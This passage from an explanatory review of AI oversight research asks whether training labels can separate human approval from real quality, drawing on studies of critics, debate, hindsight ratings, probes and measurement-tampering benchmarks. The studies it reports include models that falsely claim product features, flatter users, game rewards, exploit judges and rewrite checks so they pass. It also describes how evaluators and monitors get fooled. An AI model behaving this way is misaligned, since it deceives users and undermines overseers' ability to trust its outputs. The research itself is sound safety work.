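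McAleese and colleagues used the planted bugs mainly to train a critic. Contractors who could see a description of the bug compared several critiques of the same altered program, and the researchers used their rankings to train CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family. Contractors agreed with each other more often when they had this description. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse in the researchers' automated tests, possibly because the rankings used to train them were less consistent.

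CriticGPT found many more planted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent around 50 minutes on each program. For naturally occurring errors, other contractors preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

The researchers then ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which was not code. When the critic reported a problem, a person read the critique and reviewed the answer. In 24% of these reviews, the person agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When second raters reviewed "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave similarly low ratings in only 6% of cases.

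These answers had already earned full approval, so the lower ratings are the kind of label that ordinary data lack. The two percentages can't be compared directly, because the critic had selected the answers behind the first figure and because a critique can lead a reviewer to see a fault that isn't there. CriticGPT alone reported more nonexistent bugs than people working with it, who reported more than people working without it.

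McAleese and colleagues warn that critics could introduce new, consistent biases into the labels. If a critic always objected to a harmless programming style, for example, raters might start to mark that style down, and a reward model would learn to do the same. Planted bugs were also more severe on average than natural ones and harder for people to catch. CriticGPT learned to pass over some kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs.

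### Debate before a judge who lacks the text

In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. Each debater is meant to expose the other's errors, so that the judge can recognise the right answer without being able to work it out alone.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this with QuALITY questions about science-fiction stories. The judges could not read the story, but each debater could quote from it in three short arguments, and a tool marked which quotations were genuine. They compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. Consultancy resembles ordinary feedback, where a rater sees an output and the case for it but nobody points out its flaws.

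Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy, and 60% with only the question and the two answers. A language model judge scored 76%, 54% and 48%.

Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive by generating up to 16 arguments and keeping the one another model judged most convincing. The judging model became less accurate when consultants were more persuasive, which matches what Wen and colleagues found when they trained models for approval. But its accuracy rose with more persuasive debaters, because the extra persuasiveness helped the side with the right answer more. Training for a judge's approval could therefore narrow the gap between approval and quality in a debate, although it widens that gap when only one side speaks.

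The result depends heavily on the verified quotations. Khan and colleagues say that, without them, a debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer was right, and the judge couldn't find out. Their debaters also differed from the judges only in having the text, whereas future models may reason in ways that judges can't follow.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate without hidden text in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technical subjects before non-experts. In five experiments with 507 people, reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy after consultancy was about 50%. When several judges' votes were combined and weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Even after a debate, a single judge's label was wrong about two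 times in five.

When these researchers asked about a *related* claim after the debate, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the increase was not statistically significant. When judges discussed their answers in panels that lacked diversity, those in a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than those in a minority with the wrong answer corrected it. In diverse panels, the pattern reversed. A developer who lets similar judges confer may therefore lose some of the labels that could have separated approval from quality.

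Debate may also help least with the raters who make the most mistakes, where labels that separate approval from quality are most needed. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged disputed claims about COVID-19. Debate improved accuracy by 15.2% for judges with mainstream views but by only 4.7% for sceptical judges, who had misjudged the claims more often at the start.

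Elasky and colleagues tested debate as a way to label a model's answers for training. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a second model (the critic) said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model (the judge) decided whether the solution was right. They checked the judge's verdicts against tests or answer keys. For three of the five combinations of models, the critic cut the rate at which the judge accepted wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points, with little change in how often the judge rejected right ones. For the other two, the critic made no difference.

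In the successful combinations, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Further rounds of argument added no measurable benefit, so a developer could get most of the benefit from one critique. Elasky and colleagues point out that five combinations are too few to establish a rule. But developers can easily measure both conditions on problems with known answers before relying on debate elsewhere.

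A human judge can also carry out a good check badly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) states its guarantees in terms of how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person performs the check wrongly. If a check lets through one false claim in ten, three independent checks let through one in a thousand. But if the same gap in the judge's knowledge causes every failure, three checks are no better than one.

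### Judgements made after the outcome

Raters often have to guess what will happen if somebody follows a piece of advice, and the advice itself can distort the guess. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, therefore had raters judge advice after learning the outcome. They distinguish two values that a rating could measure:

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\left[U(s, z)\right] \qquad\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\left[U(s, z)\right]$$

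Here $z$ is the user's state of mind after the conversation and $s$ is the state of the world, such as which features a television has. $U(s,z)$ is the benefit she gets from what she does next. For the foresight value, $s$ comes from her own beliefs $b$, so an assistant can raise its rating by making her too optimistic. For the hindsight value, $s$ comes from a separate source $P$, so the assistant can still influence which television she buys but not which features it has.

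Lang and colleagues' correction for raters who see only part of what happened addresses the same distortion, but it requires the developer to know what the raters believed, while hindsight feedback requires only the outcome.

Liang and colleagues trained small Llama models to advise shoppers, diners and students choosing courses. Only the assistant could see all the features of the three options. The shopper's true utility was −1 for buying something that lacked a required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying a suitable item, with 1 for the cheapest. For each task, they trained on 10,000 comparisons in which a larger language model played the user and revealed the outcome. They then tested two versions of the shopping assistant on 200 people in ten scenarios:

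| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were nearly the same for both assistants, so a developer who collected only those would have seen no reason to prefer either one. In one example, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution. None of the three televisions had it, but the assistant trained on immediate ratings claimed that two did.

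In this study, participants who bought nothing got no further information. An assistant that talked people out of a good purchase could therefore keep its high rating unless somebody told them what they had missed. In settings other than shopping, the outcome may take years to appear, and good advice sometimes turns out badly. Liang and colleagues say that longer chains of cause and effect will need a more elaborate method.

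They also simulated the outcomes during training, to avoid exposing real people to bad advice. They argue that inaccuracies in the simulation do little harm because the assistant can't influence them with what it says. That removes the incentive to deceive the user about the outcome. But if the simulator overrated a product, an assistant could still earn reward by recommending it.

### Three ways to build the missing dataset

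Christiano and colleagues use an imaginary diamond vault to ask whether any dataset could separate what is correct from what looks correct to a human. For each source of labels they propose, they look for an evaluation simulator that would still fit those labels.

Their opening proposal resembles planting bugs. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the observers, and then labels what really happened. Suppose the camera has 100 software flaws that a human could think of. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An observer checks 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that simulates this observer gets the case wrong, while the honest reporter gets it right.

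The counterexample is a reporter that simulates a more thorough observer, one who checks all 100 flaws. In practice, this reporter would draw the best conclusions it could with human concepts, so it would miss the operator's tricks only when the predictor had missed them too. The honest reporter would also miss them in those cases, so no training example favours honesty any longer. But the simulator still fails if the AI exploits a fact about transistors that no human knows.

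People could learn such facts, so one proposal is to use AI assistants to speed up science. The operator would then use the new knowledge to stage tampering that the thorough but less informed observer can't detect. Training assistants to do this safely is itself hard. Debate is one suggested solution, and Christiano and colleagues assume that it works and that the assistants are honest.

Their objection is that the predictor learns by gradient descent, the automatic adjustment that trains neural networks, and this may find useful patterns with less computation than any process that ends in human understanding. Training a network to predict how proteins fold could take much less computation than training one that also explains why. If developers can use only a little more computation than the predictor used, the predictor may keep some knowledge that the assistants can't pass on. A reporter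 that simulates the best-informed human would fit every label but miss tampering that relied on this knowledge.

The last proposal, *imitative generalisation*, is to skip the science and search directly for the model of the world that lets humans make the best predictions. The search covers possible changes to how people think about the world, estimates how well people would predict after each change, and keeps the best one. People would then use the resulting model to run the vault and label the results.

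But the model that predicts best might not use ordinary concepts. It could represent everything in terms of fields, with nothing that corresponds to diamonds or robbers. The people using it could then predict each frame of the video but not tell whether the diamond was still there, so they couldn't write the label. They would still have to find familiar concepts inside an unfamiliar model, which is the problem they started with.

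Christiano and colleagues conclude that better data must be combined with a way to favour the honest reporter among all the reporters that fit the data. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reports 197 later proposals from other people and gives counterexamples to the main types of proposal.

### Confounding is relative to an evaluator

Ordinary training data can have the same structure that the counterexamples share. Suppose an expert relabels all 1,000 comparisons from the earlier example, in which hurried raters get 100 conflict cases wrong. The table counts the disagreements between her labels and each of three models.

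| What the model predicts | Errors if nothing fools the expert | Errors if 10 cases fool her |
|---|---|---|
| The hurried raters' approval | 100 | 90 |
| The expert's approval | 0 | 0 |
| Quality | 0 | 10 |

In both columns, her labels rule out the model of hurried approval, but a model of *her* approval fits them perfectly. If she makes no mistakes, her approval always matches quality, so the data can't show which of them a model has learned. If she makes ten mistakes, her approval fits the data better than quality does, just as the raters' approval fit the original data better.

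The same dataset can therefore separate one evaluator's approval from quality and leave another's completely confounded with it. Labels from a better source rule out models that simulate weaker evaluators, but not a model that simulates the strongest evaluator that supplied labels. This applies to test suites too, because a model that has learned "passes these tests" fits their labels at least as well as one that has learned "works", even though the two differ on the folder called "safedir2".

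### Is the strongest available evaluator good enough?

The expert's approval may be a good enough substitute for quality for many purposes. A model of it makes the right choice in at least 990 of the 1,000 comparisons, against 900 for a model of hurried approval. If the deployed system faces similar questions, developers may not care whether it has learned quality or the expert's verdict. The distinction matters when the system faces questions that would fool the expert too, or when training makes it search for them.

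Simulating a stronger evaluator is also harder. An observer who considers 100 software flaws takes more computation to imitate than one who considers three, but better labels don't make honest reporting any more complicated. If a learning method favours solutions that need less computation, each improvement could therefore make it less likely to produce a simulator. Mixing labels from tests, specialists and outcomes may help for a related reason, since no single evaluator's approval fits them all. A model could still learn all three evaluators' habits if it can tell which of them will judge each case.

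Christiano and colleagues don't deny that such measures could work. They plan for the worst case because they fear that techniques suited to human-level AI could fail soon after AI passes that level, leaving little time to replace them. They still expect some of the simplest approaches to be part of any practical attempt.

Some evidence supports their fear. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that tried several forms of oversight in four games and found that each succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger. Carro and colleagues describe two experiments from 2026 that trained models by debate. One reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary AI feedback, while the other improved mathematical reasoning but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge. The strongest available evaluator is a standard that changes over time, and training may steer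 the policy toward that evaluator's weak points.

### How many separating labels, and at what cost?

At equal weight, it takes more than 100 perfect labels to outweigh the 100 from fooled raters, but real reference judgements are sometimes wrong. If a source labels a conflict case correctly with probability $a$, then among $n$ new conflict cases approval makes about $na$ errors and quality makes about $n(1-a)$, plus the original 100. Quality fits better when

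$$n > \frac{100}{2a - 1}$$

The table applies this formula to accuracies from the studies. Its results are optimistic because the accuracies are averages over all questions, while conflict cases are by definition the ones that mislead people.

| Source of labels | Accuracy | Labels needed to outweigh 100 fooled ones |
|---|---|---|
| A perfect reference | 100% | 101 |
| Debate with verified quotations, human judge (Khan and colleagues) | 88% | about 130 |
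| Four people with a model, QuALITY (Bowman and colleagues) | 86% | about 140 |
| Four people with a model, MMLU (Bowman and colleagues) | 78% | about 180 |
| Debate without hidden text, several judges voting (Carro and colleagues) | 65% | about 330 |
| Debate without hidden text, one judge (Carro and colleagues) | 58% | about 660 |

If the source is right on fewer than half of the conflict cases, no number of labels is enough. Giving each label more weight proportionally reduces the number needed, so with a weight of ten the developer needs about 11 perfect labels, but it also multiplies the effect of any mistake the source repeats.

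The cost comes mostly from finding the cases. At the rates McAleese and colleagues report, to find 100 flawed answers that raters had called flawless, a developer would have to recheck about 1,700 at random, or about 420 that a critic had flagged. If each check took 50 minutes, as a code review did, that would take about 1,400 hours or 350 hours. At $20 an hour, the minimum that Bowman and colleagues' contractor paid, it would cost about $28,000 or $7,000. Specialists who charge $100 an hour would cost five times as much. Most answers that aren't code should take less time to check.

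Debate can be cheaper where the evidence is easy to quote. Khan and colleagues' judges apparently made 6,476 judgements in just over 1,000 hours, or a little over nine minutes each. At that speed, 130 labels take about 20 hours and cost $400, if the developer already knows which questions fool people. Tests cost almost nothing per label once somebody has written them.

None of these studies was designed to find the smallest number of labels that would change what a model learns. Liang and colleagues replaced all the ordinary labels with 10,000 comparisons per task, which shows only that 10,000 were enough. On Waterbirds, where the labels always matched the bird, 56 waterbirds on land were enough for reweighting to help. For one recognisable kind of mistake, a few hundred to a few thousand reference labels seems a reasonable guess, which a company that trains large models could easily afford.

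The budget grows with the number of different mistakes that raters make, since a reward model may learn nothing about invented statistics from labels on hidden security flaws. New labels are also needed in each round of training, as the outputs change. If no available evaluator can detect a mistake, spending more only adds labels with the same error.

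## Can the two be told apart without better labels?

Reference judgements cost money, and for some outputs nobody can supply them. Developers might therefore look for information that the ratings don't contain, either in unrated outputs or inside the model. Error-based detection uses neither, because it only compares a model's choices with the labels.

If approval and quality agree throughout the training data, a developer could train a model of each and see where the two models differ on new cases. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, trained three models that gave the same answers to most questions about a set of photographs while relying on different parts of the pictures. To choose among such models, a developer needs extra information, such as expert knowledge or labelled examples from new conditions.

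### Training heads to disagree

Lee and colleagues, who gave the example of cows on grass and camels on sand, designed a method called DivDis for this situation. It uses one network with several *heads*, which are separate output layers that share the rest of the network. Besides the labelled training data, it needs unlabelled examples from the conditions in which the model will be used. The method has four steps:

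1. Train every head to predict the labels in the training data.
2. At the same time, push the heads' predictions on the unlabelled examples towards statistical independence.
3. Rank the unlabelled examples by how much the heads differ on them, and ask somebody to label the top few (16 in most of the experiments).
4. Keep the head that gets the most of these right.

The first two steps minimise a single loss:

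$$\sum_i \mathcal{L}_{\text{label}}(f_i) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i \neq j} I(f_i, f_j) + \lambda_2 \sum_i \mathcal{L}_{\text{balance}}(f_i)$$

Here $f_i$ is one of the heads, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}}$ measures how badly it fits the training labels. $I$ is the *mutual information* between two heads, which measures how much one head's predictions on the unlabelled examples reveal about the other's. The last term is optional and discourages a head from giving every unlabelled example the same label. The two $\lambda$s set the strength of the mutual information term and the last term.

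Two heads that always disagree are not independent. Suppose that each head sorts the same 100 unlabelled animals into 50 cows and 50 camels. If they disagree about all 100, one head reverses the other's answers and uses the same feature. Their mutual information is then one bit, the same as if they agreed about all 100. It falls to zero when the second head agrees with the first about half of the animals the first calls cows and half of those it calls camels. This would happen if one head classified by animal, the other classified by background, and half of the cows and half of the camels stood on sand.

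Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on three benchmarks after removing every training example that broke the shortcut. In Waterbirds, this left only birds on matching backgrounds. They made several tasks from CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. In one, the label was whether the person's mouth was slightly open and the shortcut was lipstick, and in another, the label was attractiveness and the shortcut was a smile. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the shortcut was negation words such as "never". The table gives accuracy on the worst group.

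| Task with complete confounding | Random guessing | Ordinary training | Just Train Twice | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 50.0% | 7.0% | 26.5% | 82.4% |
| CelebA, open mouth | 50.0% | 57.0% | 51.2% | 85.6% |
| CelebA, attractiveness | 50.0% | 41.1% | 59.8% | 68.5% |
| MultiNLI | 33.3% | 22.8% | 40.5% | 71.5% |

Just Train Twice, which gives extra weight to a first model's errors, reached 86.7% on the original Waterbirds. Without the exceptions, it had no useful examples to weight more heavily, and it did worse than guessing.

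This comparison gives DivDis an advantage because it also learned from the unlabelled examples. But Lee and colleagues also gave labelled examples from the new conditions to two other methods, one of which retrained only the network's last layer. DivDis outperformed both when it had four such labels and they had 128. It does not do better on every dataset that has exceptions. On the standard CelebA task, it reached 55.0% on the worst group, compared with 81.1% for Just Train Twice.

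### Listing what a concept could mean

Stuart Armstrong, who proved with Mindermann that behaviour alone cannot reveal preferences, has worked on a more general version of this idea. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an AXRP podcast interview, he uses the term *model splintering* for what happens when the features behind a goal stop occurring together. *Concept extrapolation* is the task of extending the goal sensibly to the new situation.

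His example is a system that earns reward for pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" written on them, but not for pictures of unsmiling people marked "sad". Later it becomes able to change the writing, so the face and the word no longer have to match. At that point, the system should generate several possible interpretations of the reward. A person can then say whether the face or the word matters.

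Armstrong sees asking a person as a stopgap for current systems and does not expect it to work for AI systems much more capable than people. He also thinks choosing among the candidates is the easier part. If a system's candidates include both videos of happy people and actual happy people, most of the problem is already solved, because the right answer is among them.

Telling the two apart without better labels is hard because the same data can be split into features in many ways. Armstrong describes images that show either two zeros or two ones, one above the other. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a classifier could also use any single curve of either digit. The unlabelled data determine which features are worth separating. If they include many images with a zero above a one, those features are the top and bottom digits. If they instead combine the left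 half of one digit with the right half of another, the features worth separating are different.

An experiment by Lee and colleagues shows that a set of heads can miss a predictive feature that is hard to learn. They combined four small pictures into each image, and in the training data any one of the four was enough to predict the label. With four heads, the best head for the handwritten digit scored 99.4% when only the digit determined the answer. The best head for the photograph of an object, the hardest of the four, scored 53.4%, where guessing would give 50%. A model trained directly on the photograph reached 68.7%, so the heads had barely learned a feature that could be learned better. If quality is much harder to detect than a confident tone, a set of heads may include several that track tone and none that track quality.

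### What would this do with ratings?

A developer could apply DivDis to ratings by giving a reward model several heads, training them all on the raters' choices, and using pairs of the policy's latest outputs as the unlabelled data. Lee and colleagues did not test this. They experimented on pairs of sentences and on images, including medical scans.

The method assumes that more than one rule fits the labels. This holds for the 1,000 agreeing cases in the earlier example, but not when raters have been fooled in 100 of them. In a small synthetic test, DivDis recovered the intended rule even though noise made it fit the labels less well than the shortcut. But every fooled label still makes the quality rule fit worse in the first step. Armstrong raises a similar difficulty with his own approach, which is that the literal reading of a reward always explains the training data best because it fits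 perfectly. He believes that the intended reading usually explains the data almost as well and is much easier to find than an arbitrary one, but says he has not proved this.

Even if approval and quality fit the labels equally well, the heads may learn a different pair of features. Approval and quality usually agree, so they are far from independent. If they conflict in one unlabelled pair in ten, and each favours the first output half the time, their mutual information is about 0.53 bits. The loss would be lower if one head learned quality and the other learned a feature unrelated to quality in the new outputs, such as length, provided that length also predicted the training labels.

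More conflict cases among the unlabelled pairs would help. Lee and colleagues arranged something similar for chest X-rays, where an ordinary model may detect a collapsed lung from the drain that doctors use to treat it. They chose the unlabelled images so that half showed a drain. To do the same with ratings, a developer would need to know which pairs are likely to be conflict cases. Pairing a trained policy's answers with the original model's would supply more conflict cases without that knowledge, but in the earlier example of 100 answers their share rose only from 6% to 13%.

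Suppose the heads do split into approval and quality. The third step of DivDis is to find the pairs on which they differ most and have someone judge them. If that person is an ordinary rater who is fooled by all 16 pairs, the approval head matches all 16 judgments and the quality head matches none. DivDis then chooses the approval head, even though those pairs were the right ones to ask about.

An expert who never errs could choose correctly from a single conflict case. If a tenth of comparisons are conflict cases, a developer who picked comparisons at random would need to send her 29 to have a 95% chance of including at least one. DivDis could therefore reduce the number of reference judgements, but someone who can recognise the raters' mistake still has to make the choice.

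Armstrong suggests being conservative across the candidate rewards instead of choosing one. One way is to add their logarithms, so that an output with a very low score on any of them does badly overall. Among the earlier 100 answers, ten were both correct and convincing, and a policy trained to satisfy both an approval head and a quality head would favour those ten, without anyone needing to know which head was which. The policy would give up many correct but unconvincing answers, which seems a modest loss, but the approach fails if no head has learned quality. Armstrong calls it a placeholder for a full method and notes that it does not work for candidates that directly oppose each other.

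### Reading the answer from a model's activations

A model may contain information about quality that its outputs do not reveal, and researchers look for it by training probes on the model's internal activations. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested this method on models they had trained to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contains the name Bob. In the addition task, a model with Bob in the prompt accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

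Mallen and colleagues trained eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions, producing 96 quirky models. They then trained probes in Alice's contexts and tested them in Bob's. In the hardest version, they trained the probes on only the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's.

They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The floor was a probe trained to predict Bob's wrong answers, and the ceiling was a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between them when only the name changed, and 75% when the questions also became harder. With the harder questions, its AUROC was 0.79, against a ceiling of about 0.87.

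These results are good given how little the training data did to determine what a probe would learn. In Alice's contexts, the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe could learn to report either. Which one it learned depended largely on the layer. Probes on the middle layers mostly continued to report the correct answer in Bob's contexts, while those on later layers sometimes switched to the model's wrong output. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer where a probe did nearly as well as the best one on familiar data. Their evidence that this works depends on knowing the correct answers in Bob's contexts, which a developer might not know.

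Two of their probing methods learned without labels by looking for a direction in which a statement and its negation receive opposite values. These probes rarely switched to the model's output, but they were less accurate, and they got worse when trained on all the data, including Bob's contexts, instead of only Alice's easy questions.

A probe that passes these tests may be reporting what Alice would answer rather than what is true. Alice is always right, so both kinds of probe get the same score. To tell them apart, researchers would need a third character who is right about easy questions and makes predictable mistakes on hard ones, like the engineer who misses subtle bugs. They could then train a probe on this character's easy answers and check whether its outputs on the hard questions match the character's answers or the correct ones.

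The names may also make the task easier than it would be with ratings. Mallen and colleagues built a detector that learned the usual pattern of probe outputs across layers from Alice's easy questions and flagged departures from it. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95, and did best where the model's answers differed most between the two names. But the comparisons in which raters were fooled have no marker like Bob's name. This difference seems to matter, because the probe that caught a sleeper agent failed on a model trained for approval.

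### When every measurement looks good

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, set a task closer to learning from ratings. In their datasets, the model learns to predict several measurements of an outcome, and some of its training examples contain *measurement tampering*, which makes every measurement look good although the outcome is bad. Mallen and colleagues point out that nobody fine-tunes these models on the truth itself, whereas they had fine-tuned their own models on it in Alice's contexts.

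One of the four datasets consists of short Python programs that model the diamond vault. A list holds a diamond, and then a protector and a robber each run some code. Three checks test whether the list's contents are shiny enough, hard enough and described as a diamond. In one example, the protector rewrites the shininess and description checks so that they always pass, and the robber then replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock.

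The training data have two parts. The *trusted* set has 5,000 programs simple enough to rule out tampering, so the checks are always right. The *untrusted* set has 20,000 programs:

| What happened in the untrusted program | Number | All three checks pass? | Diamond still there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real positive | 8,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Fake positive | 2,000 | Yes | No |
| Every check fails | 7,000 | No | No |
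| Checks give mixed results | 3,000 | No | Almost never |

If the label is whether all three checks pass, a model that predicts the checks makes no errors, while a model that predicts whether the diamond is there makes about 2,000, nearly all on fake positives. The fake positives therefore correspond to cases where approval and quality conflict because raters were fooled, and the trusted programs correspond to cases where approval and quality agree.

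A technique succeeds here if it gives real positives higher scores than fake ones. The techniques that Roger and colleagues tried did this better than simple baselines on most of the datasets, but fell short of the best possible performance. The researchers also argue informally that tampering has structural features that might make it reliably detectable. In the diamond example, making all three checks pass required a decoy and two rewritten functions. Ratings may have fewer such features, since a confident tone alone could raise a rater's scores for accuracy, clarity and helpfulness.

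A developer with ordinary ratings would also have to decide which comparisons to trust. Comparisons on short factual questions might be trustworthy if the raters had time to look up the answers.

The datasets differ in how they establish the truth. For the diamond, the truth follows from what the code does. Another dataset has 3,825 training stories in which an AI must earn a certain profit and may instead deceive its auditor. GPT-4 wrote the stories, predicted what the auditor would find and judged whether the company had the money. A detector that scores well on these stories has learned to match GPT-4's judgement of the outcome rather than the auditor's, but GPT-4's judgement could also be wrong.

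### Labels that predict one another

Instead of searching activations, Wen, Ankner and colleagues, in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, have a pretrained model invent labels for a whole dataset and look for a set that fits together. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), gives each set of labels $D$ a score:

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P\left(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\right) - I(D)$$

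The sum measures *mutual predictability*. For each example $x_i$, the model is given all the other examples with their labels, and $P$ is the probability it then assigns to the label $y_i$. A high total means the labels seem to follow one rule the model can infer. $I(D)$ counts logical contradictions, such as calling two solutions to the same problem correct when their final answers differ. This penalty helps exclude trivial schemes such as labelling everything "true". The constant $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two parts.

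Trying every possible set of labels would take too long, so the search starts with a few random labels, often eight. It then adds or revises one label at a time, choosing the label to which the model gives the highest probability and repairing any contradictions. It keeps every change that raises the score and, to avoid getting stuck, some that lower it, though it does this less often as the search continues.

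Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned models on the resulting labels. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, a 70-billion-parameter model did about as well as when trained on the correct labels, and an 8-billion-parameter model did moderately worse. This is encouraging because approval and truth differ on popular false beliefs, but the models may have seen these public questions in their earlier training.

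In their most direct test, the task was to pick which of two blog posts a man had written. People were right about 60% of the time, while ICM reached 80%, the same as training on the correct labels, so the method must have found something other than human judgement. But human judgement may have been an unlikely pattern for it to find here, since a model has probably read far more text that reveals its author's gender than guesses about anonymous bloggers. When answers can be confident but wrong, the model may have learned both what convinces people and what is true.

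ICM also beat training on human labels for Alpaca, a dataset of comparisons between two responses. That result is weaker evidence about quality, because correctness was judged by a majority vote of four people. If labels predict that vote better than one person's choices do, they are better labels of approval.

Wen and colleagues then trained a reward model without human labels, using nearly 400,000 examples from the data used for Claude 3.5 Haiku. It scored 75.0% on RewardBench, compared with 72.2% for a reward model trained on the human labels. A policy trained with the unsupervised reward model won 60% of comparisons against one trained with the human-label reward model. Another reward model judged those comparisons, so they do not show whether the winning answers were more accurate or only more appealing to a reward model.

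ICM also can't use coherence to find a preference that the model has no reason to associate with quality. When Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, ICM did no better than guessing.

Approval has the opposite problem, because a language model can easily represent the concept "which answer would people prefer?" Suppose the model labels 1,000 comparisons by approval, and the average log-probability it gives each label, given the other labels, is $\log 0.90$. If the labels follow quality instead, the average is $\log 0.85$. The totals are about −105 and −163, so the approval labels score higher under ICM. The consistency check for comparisons does not help, since it only rules out labeling both A as better than B and B as better than A, and neither set of labels does that. The check is more useful for mathematics, because two solutions with different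 answers cannot both be right, even though a rater might be convinced by both.

### Does consistency favour truth?

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested what happens when a model with a known fault learns to be more consistent. *Consistency training* trains a model to give similar answers across different prompts, formats or samples, with little or no outside labelling. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, applied seven such methods to 108 models, each of which they had deliberately given one of four faults. ICM also relies on agreement within a model, but it was not one of the seven methods tested.

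The researchers' method of producing sycophancy is a small example of complete confounding. They trained models on conversations in which a user proposes the greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model confirms it. The user was always right, so "confirm correct answers" and "confirm whatever the user says" fitted the data equally well. When they tested the models on users who were wrong, such as one who thinks the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8, many models confirmed the wrong answers too. The researchers excluded training runs that did not produce sycophancy, so the experiment does not show how often models learn the wrong rule.

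Two of the seven methods compare a plain prompt with one that adds a misleading cue, such as the user's own wrong answer. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) trains the model to answer the second prompt as it answered the first. Activation consistency training (ACT) instead trains the model's internal activations to match across the two prompts. The table shows the average change in each fault, in percentage points.

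| Fault | Change after ACT | Change after BCT |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Broad misbehaviour after narrow training on bad advice | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Reliance on a spurious correlation | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 | +10.0 |

The increase in sycophancy after BCT was not statistically reliable, since sycophancy fell in seven of the 20 BCT runs. But across all the runs on sycophantic models, it fell in only a quarter.

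Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training removes faults that vary and strengthens faults that are already regular. They found that the outputs of a smaller and a larger model on the same prompts differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. Sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise, while the reward hacks took many forms. If this explanation is right, consistency training would do little against systematic rater errors, which are regular by definition.

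Selecting or revising answers seems to have contributed to the increase. Sycophancy barely changed (−0.7 points) when a model retrained on its own single answer to each prompt, but it rose by 7.8 points when the model first revised its answers. Using an outside reward model to choose the answers also increased sycophancy.

The effect also depended on the starting model. In Llama 3.1, consistency training increased sycophancy by 19.8 points on average in the base models but left it almost unchanged in the versions already trained with instruction tuning and human feedback. Earlier researchers had reduced sycophancy with ACT and BCT. Africa and Mani explain that the models in that earlier work mostly answered the plain prompts honestly, so consistency training spread the honest answers to the misleading prompts. Their own models often gave sycophantic answers even to the plain prompts.

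They advise developers to reduce sycophancy before consistency training and to test for it again afterwards. Testing was easy with greatest common divisors because anyone can check them by arithmetic.
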